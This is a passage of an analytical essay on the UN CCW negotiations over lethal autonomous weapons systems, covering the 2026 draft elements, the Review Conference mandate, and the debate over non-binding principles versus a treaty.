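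These measures cover much of what the principles left out in the case of the commander with the loitering munition, including her ability to stop it. Read literally, the last one would also rule out attacks on soldiers. But all of them are worded with "should", as are most of the principles.

### The text of September 2026

In den Bosch issued another rolling text in June and a draft report in July. In August the ICRC welcomed the draft's characterisation and prohibitions and urged states not to weaken the characterisation. The Group then met from 31 August to 4 September to finish the report.

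That Friday, according to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained how he understood the characterisation. He said a system should be judged by what it "is capable of" doing, not what its makers designed it for, so a state cannot exempt a weapon by describing its purpose differently. On his reading, the exception for human-chosen targets can apply if the people planning an attack have themselves picked out a specific target or a particular formation. It does not apply if they have chosen only a class of targets and the system finds the individual targets. The loitering munition would therefore count as a LAWS, because its commander chose only a type of radar. The six-state paper had made a similar distinction in 2022, when it focused on weapons whose operator does not identify a specific target before activation.

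In den Bosch then suspended the session, stopped the clock and asked delegates to return at 7.30 in the evening. The official date of adoption is 4 September, and *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) gives the same date. The Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement on Saturday 5 September.

The Washington Post reported three weeks later that the United States and Russia had weakened the text. It relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it had reviewed, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). As relayed in Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026), diplomats from the two countries revised the text intensively in the last 15 hours and deleted a requirement that these weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. The two governments also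 forced out a requirement that humans review targets selected by artificial intelligence, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026).

Statements by governments support part of this account. The United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records states' reactions the week after adoption, when they met to prepare the Review Conference. Austria complained that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. It did not name those delegations, so the claim that they were the United States and Russia rests on the Post's sources. Panama regretted the lack of ethical considerations and of practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. France listed further gaps, including reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's ability to change its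 mission parameters. Türkiye was still explaining its reading of a paragraph on mission parameters on the Friday, so states probably removed or cut back that provision in the final hours. The United States said that some gaps, such as the one on modified weapons, remained because the Group had run out of time.

日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the conference documents, summarises the elements that remained. Under these, states should operate the weapons under responsible human command and control, place appropriate limits on their targets, duration and area, and be able to stop or disable them where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and operators' tendency to trust a machine too much. A ban on weapons whose behaviour cannot be predicted was dropped, despite broad support. The ICRC concluded that states had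 reaffirmed general rules of IHL but had not agreed on the content of specific prohibitions and restrictions.

The 2019 wording fared better than the newer provisions. The adopted elements keep the statement from principle (b) that responsibility cannot pass to machines, and the human chain of command from principle (d). Italy confirmed that they also reaffirm the full application of IHL, the subject of principle (a). Türkiye's statement shows that the near-final text on weapons reviews had returned to "must", as in principle (e).

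The biggest change from 2019 concerns control. The United States, which had refused the phrase "human control" seven years earlier, praised the paragraphs on "control and human judgment" as a critical advance. The new wording suits the United States because "human" describes only the judgement. Russia called human control important for compliance with IHL, but wanted each state to decide what form it should take.

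Türkiye also put on record that the elements create no new obligations, that "must" refers only to duties a state already has, and that "control and human judgment" sets no standard beyond existing IHL. It opposed treating the Group's work as a step towards a binding instrument. India viewed the link with the 2019 principles more favourably, saying that the elements "build upon and concretize" them. It also wanted a future mandate to let states discuss how they were implementing the principles at home.

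Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the Group's progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Austria, Switzerland and South Africa also wanted negotiations to follow. Panama doubted that more discussion was worth the cost, and proposed a maximum of five meeting days if the Review Conference only renewed the old mandate.

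### How many states wanted negotiations?

On 29 October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, voted on a draft resolution calling on the CCW's parties to begin negotiating an instrument. According to 日本時事新聞, 163 states voted in favour, 5 voted against and 9 abstained. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The General Assembly decides by majority, so these five could not stop the resolution, but the resolution could not oblige the CCW to negotiate.

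Fewer governments explicitly wanted a binding treaty. Midway through the Review Conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The Swiss news service Swissinfo, quoted by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reported nearly 100. Neither number is directly comparable with the 30 states of 2019, because those states had called for a ban and not just binding rules.

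### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November under the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni. The parties could not adopt its agenda or rules of procedure. They had three competing proposals for the Group's next mandate before them.

| Proposal or decision | Product | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
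| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Decision adopted | Instrument of undecided nature | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The United States argued that states could revise a non-binding text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratifications. It also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The seven governments that wanted a protocol within a year answered that states should settle the remaining questions in negotiations instead of repeating the same discussions.

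The most detailed account of the last night comes from Magnus Løvold, a campaigner at Lex International. According to his *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), early in the week a clear majority supported the proposal for a protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, its key words were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday night its supporters made one concession after another, replacing the "protocol" with an instrument that had binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then giving up the presumption.

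At about two in the morning, the draft mandate on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both had been removed, and states had agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold also holds the United States responsible, because it had joined Russia in weakening the text earlier in the week. Swissinfo also named the United States among the opponents of a mandate for a binding instrument.

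Under the adopted mandate, the Group will examine how existing IHL applies to LAWS, which measures would help states comply, and whether states need to codify or develop the law. The Group moves from drafting elements to drafting the instrument itself. It must also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. It will need consensus on both the text and the recommendation. The conference also endorsed the September elements, which gives them the same political standing as the eleven principles but no more legal force.

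The ICRC regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward. The Group will hold its first session under the new mandate from 1 to 5 March 2027.

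## Are the principles a weak substitute for a treaty?

The Review Conference put off deciding the legal form of the next instrument until 2028 at the earliest. Campaigners have warned since 2019 that governments were settling for non-binding texts instead of a treaty, and have made several complaints about the eleven principles.

### Repeating existing law

Principles (a), (b), (d) and (e) mostly restate duties that states already had. Richard Moyes of Article 36 thinks this is harmful as well as redundant. Delegations at the CCW have limited speaking time, and he argues that they can comfortably spend it repeating that IHL applies, because nobody will object. They don't explain where one body of law stops and another starts, because that would take longer and might cause a dispute.

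The Dutch government (2022) rated the principles more highly, calling them the Group's most tangible result and arguing that states had used them in later years to clarify the existing rules. It also noted that states had agreed on the need to preserve human judgement when they deploy these weapons. The later drafts support the Dutch view that repeating the law did not prevent more detailed work. But the basic disagreement over what IHL requires continued after that work, since the mandate of November 2026 again tasks the Group with examining how existing law applies.

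### No prohibition, reporting or enforcement

The 11 principles do not prohibit any weapon. States do not have to report how they apply the principles, and no body checks whether they do. Human Rights Watch argues that clear prohibitions are easier to implement, monitor and enforce. It also expects a ban to create a stigma that influences armed groups and states outside the treaty.

The treaty that Human Rights Watch proposed in 2020 has three parts:

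- A general obligation would require states to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force.
- Prohibitions would cover weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without such control, and weapons that pick out people by data such as weight, heat or sound.
- Further duties would ensure human control over all other weapons that select and engage targets.

The general obligation covers the use of force rather than a particular kind of machine, so it would apply to police operations as well as war, and to technology that the drafters had not foreseen. Human Rights Watch cites the Mine Ban Treaty as a precedent for distinguishing weapons by whether a human controls them. That treaty bans mines that a victim sets off but not those a soldier detonates by remote control.

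The ICRC (2026) wants a treaty to settle the disagreements over what IHL requires. It published a working paper on the critical elements of such a treaty three days before the Group's last session. According to Løvold, Stop Killer Robots director Nicole van Rooijen said after the Review Conference that armies were already deploying the technology and that delay put civilians at risk.

One reply is that the principles do not need their own means of enforcement because states must already prosecute war crimes, whether or not a machine was involved. This covers unlawful attacks, but not principles with no basis in existing law, such as (g) on risk assessment. A treaty could fill that gap, though it would not do so automatically. The CCW's Amended Protocol II on mines requires annual reports and criminal penalties for certain violations, whereas its protocol on blinding lasers requires neither.

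### The Alliance for Multilateralism declaration

The charge that governments used the principles to claim progress is based largely on an event in New York. On 26 September 2019, during the opening of the UN General Assembly, France and Germany presented a declaration on autonomous weapons through the Alliance for Multilateralism, a group of governments they had brought together to defend a "rules-based international order". The Group had finished its report five weeks before the declaration, and the CCW's states parties endorsed the principles seven weeks after it. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots ban treaty only credible solution* (2019) refers to dozens of foreign ministers who endorsed the declaration, while the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted at least 16 who co-signed it.

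The Alliance for Multilateralism's declaration has four short paragraphs, with the eleven principles attached. It calls on states to help develop a "normative and operational framework" at the CCW and encourages them to apply the principles worldwide. It also says that the production, use and transfer of future autonomous weapons should be firmly grounded in international law and "state-control". State control is much weaker than human control and, like the chain of command in principle (d), does not require that anyone be able to stop a weapon after launch.

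Article 36 objected that France and Germany had only relabelled the Group's text. Both governments had promised to work for a political declaration and could now argue that they had delivered one. The French Foreign Ministry's *Alliance for Multilateralism* does list the "11 Principles" among the Alliance's initiatives. Human Rights Watch called the declaration unambitious because it fell far short of a ban, and ambiguous because it used the disputed term "normative framework". Mary Wareham nevertheless described it as another step towards an inevitable treaty, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Only a new ban treaty will prevent a future of killer robots* (2019) took it as a sign that ministers wanted progress.

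In November, German Foreign Minister Heiko Maas went further and announced the first broad international consensus on "red lines" for autonomous functions in weapons (German Federal Foreign Office, *Foreign Minister Maas on agreement of guiding principles*, 2019). That was an overstatement, because the principles draw no new line. Under them, a state may build and use any autonomous weapon that existing law does not forbid.

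Governments therefore claimed more progress than they had made, but it is harder to show that they used the principles to postpone a treaty. The Alliance asked states to work on the "further elaboration and expansion" of the principles, so it did not present them as finished. Six years later, France and Germany were among the 42 states that considered the Group's draft elements ready for negotiation. They would have had little reason to join if they had wanted the principles as a permanent alternative to negotiations. Moyes (2025), in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, counts twelve other NATO members among the 42 and criticises the United Kingdom for staying out.

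### The case for guidelines

The United States still argues that IHL already governs these weapons and that guidelines are preferable to a treaty. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reports that Russia, India and Türkiye support this position. A senior diplomat told her that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States had also formally asked at least six governments to back its view of the draft. One diplomat took this as evidence that the United States was trying to reach consensus.

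Non-binding guidelines are easy to revise, which is an advantage when weapons technology changes quickly, but governments can also easily abandon them. The same is true of the national policies on which the American case relies. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua on the Washington Post's findings, describes a current example. In June 2026 President Trump ordered that the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons be updated within 90 days. The existing version, from 2023, has several provisions similar to those that the United States and Russia reportedly had removed from the UN text in September. The government had not published the new directive by late September, so those provisions may survive, but a treaty obligation would not depend on an internal review.

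Defenders also value the principles because of who accepted them. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel are all parties to the CCW, and none of them blocked the text. The Dutch government gave the participation of key countries as one reason to stay with the CCW, arguing that a treaty without them would probably be ineffective. At the UN General Assembly, 70 states agreed that the principles should continue to guide the Group's work, according to Stop Killer Robots' *70 states deliver joint statement on autonomous weapons systems*.

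NATO has also pledged to align with the principles, though this is weak evidence of their influence because its members had little to change. NATO's six principles for artificial intelligence go further in places by including reliability and the mitigation of bias. Yet the United States, a NATO member, reportedly helped in Geneva to delete a requirement for "predictable and reliable" operation. Broad acceptance of a principle is therefore a poor guide to what a government will accept in a text that might become law.

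The remaining argument for the principles is that later drafters can reuse agreed wording, as they did in the passages on responsibility and the chain of command in the September 2026 elements. But although all the states parties accepted in 2019 that "relevant ethical perspectives" should guide the Group, the United States and Russia, by the Post's account, secured the removal in 2026 of a provision on considering ethics when using these weapons. This did not strictly contradict the 2019 phrase, which concerned only the Group's discussions, but it did show that a general phrase is easier to keep than a specific duty based on it.

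The revision process also weakens the claim that consensus gives every state a fair say in the result. Tan reports that the final revisions took place with the UN's cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. The United States and Russia each had about ten lawyers working on the text, and smaller delegations could not keep up.

### Was a treaty within reach in 2019?

A treaty was not a realistic prospect within the CCW. The United States and Russia called negotiations "premature" in August 2019, and either could block them. When the states parties met in November, nearly all of the 43 that spoke in the general debate raised the subject, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities CCW November 2019* (2020). Most supported continuing the Group's work. Many of these also wanted a treaty but could not outvote the others.

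Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, says a binding rule on human control was so difficult to achieve because states needed new diplomatic language for it and were reluctant to give up a militarily useful technology while arms control in general was in decline. The principles provided some of that language but could not reduce the military incentive. Sauer still considers regulation feasible and necessary because he thinks the strategic and ethical risks outweigh the military benefits.

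Any group of willing states could legally have started negotiating a treaty outside the CCW, but none did. The roughly 30 states that wanted a ban did not include the United States, Russia or Israel. If the states parties had rejected the principles in November 2019, they would probably have spent another year in talks without them.

Principle (k), on the CCW as a forum, may still have made it easier for governments to keep the talks there. Article 36 pointed out that the principle leaves open whether a body with the CCW's working methods could achieve a meaningful outcome. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by 2026. After the Review Conference missed that deadline, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had agreed just to talk about the issue "for the 14th year", quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree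 to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the same outcome a significant achievement, though she conceded that one could see the glass as half empty.

### Would a binding text help if it only restated the law?

Løvold describes a compromise draft at the Review Conference under which a new protocol would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".

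Making principle (a) binding would change almost nothing, because IHL already applies. Making principle (e), on weapons reviews, binding would change more. The United States treats its reviews as good practice, and it would be obliged to conduct them if it joined a protocol containing that principle. A protocol could also matter by clarifying existing law. If it settled when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins, some governments would have to change their practice, even though lawyers might call the rule codification.

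A treaty that merely repeated general rules could also do some harm, because its opponents could cite it as proof that states had dealt with the problem, much as Maas cited the principles in 2019.

Content can therefore matter more than legal form. The non-binding draft of December 2025 contained more guidance for a commander than a binding copy of the eleven principles would. In September 2026, the United States and Russia reportedly resisted specific safeguards in a non-binding document as well as the mandate to negotiate a binding one, even though governments should be willing to accept more detail in a text that does not bind them. They may have resisted partly because they expected the document to become the basis of a treaty, but in that case keeping it non-binding did not secure the extra detail.

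### Blinding lasers: a ban inside the CCW

In 1995 the CCW's states parties, working under the same consensus rule, adopted a protocol that bans the use and transfer of blinding laser weapons before armies had used them in war. Human Rights Watch compares the campaign against those weapons with the one against autonomous weapons. Opponents in both campaigns argued that the weapons were abhorrent, endangered civilians and would spread to irresponsible users. Some people feared that the ban on blinding lasers would interfere with other lasers, but doctors still use lasers in eye surgery and armed forces use them against equipment.

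The protocol on blinding lasers shows that the CCW can produce a binding ban on a new technology with civilian uses, but it is a less useful guide to what the major powers will accept now. It covers only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, so armed forces could give them up and keep lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many kinds of weapon. A broad restriction would affect drones, missiles and air defences that governments consider important, and would therefore limit their armed forces much more than the laser ban did.

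### Cluster munitions: a ban outside the CCW

The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 is the usual model for states that want to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. Norway started a separate process after the CCW failed to agree on negotiations in 2006. In the Oslo Declaration of 2007, the participating governments committed to banning cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians", and they agreed on the treaty a little over a year later. It prohibits use, development, production, stockpiling and transfer, and its parties met in Laos in the autumn of 2026 (Fruet 2026, *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*).

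A majority of states can therefore write binding law quickly without waiting for unanimity, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Russia and Ukraine, which is also outside the convention, have both used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. The stigma that Human Rights Watch expects from a ban did not prevent this, though it may have discouraged use elsewhere, which is difficult to measure. The Dutch concern about a treaty without the key military powers is therefore serious, but the convention still binds the states that joined it, whereas the eleven principles are not binding on any state.

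A treaty on autonomous weapons would also be harder to verify than the ban on cluster munitions. States can count and destroy cluster munitions, but a weapon's autonomy may depend on its software. The same drone might attack a target chosen by a person or select one itself, and an observer on the ground could not tell the difference. Verification would have to rely on records of how each weapon was set up and used, which governments are reluctant to share.

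Løvold concluded after the Review Conference that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would have to go outside the CCW. The votes at the UN General Assembly suggest that a separate process would attract many participants, but a vote for negotiations at the CCW does not commit a government to negotiate without the United States and Russia. France and Germany have so far supported negotiations only within the CCW, and a treaty without them would have much less influence on the European arms industry.
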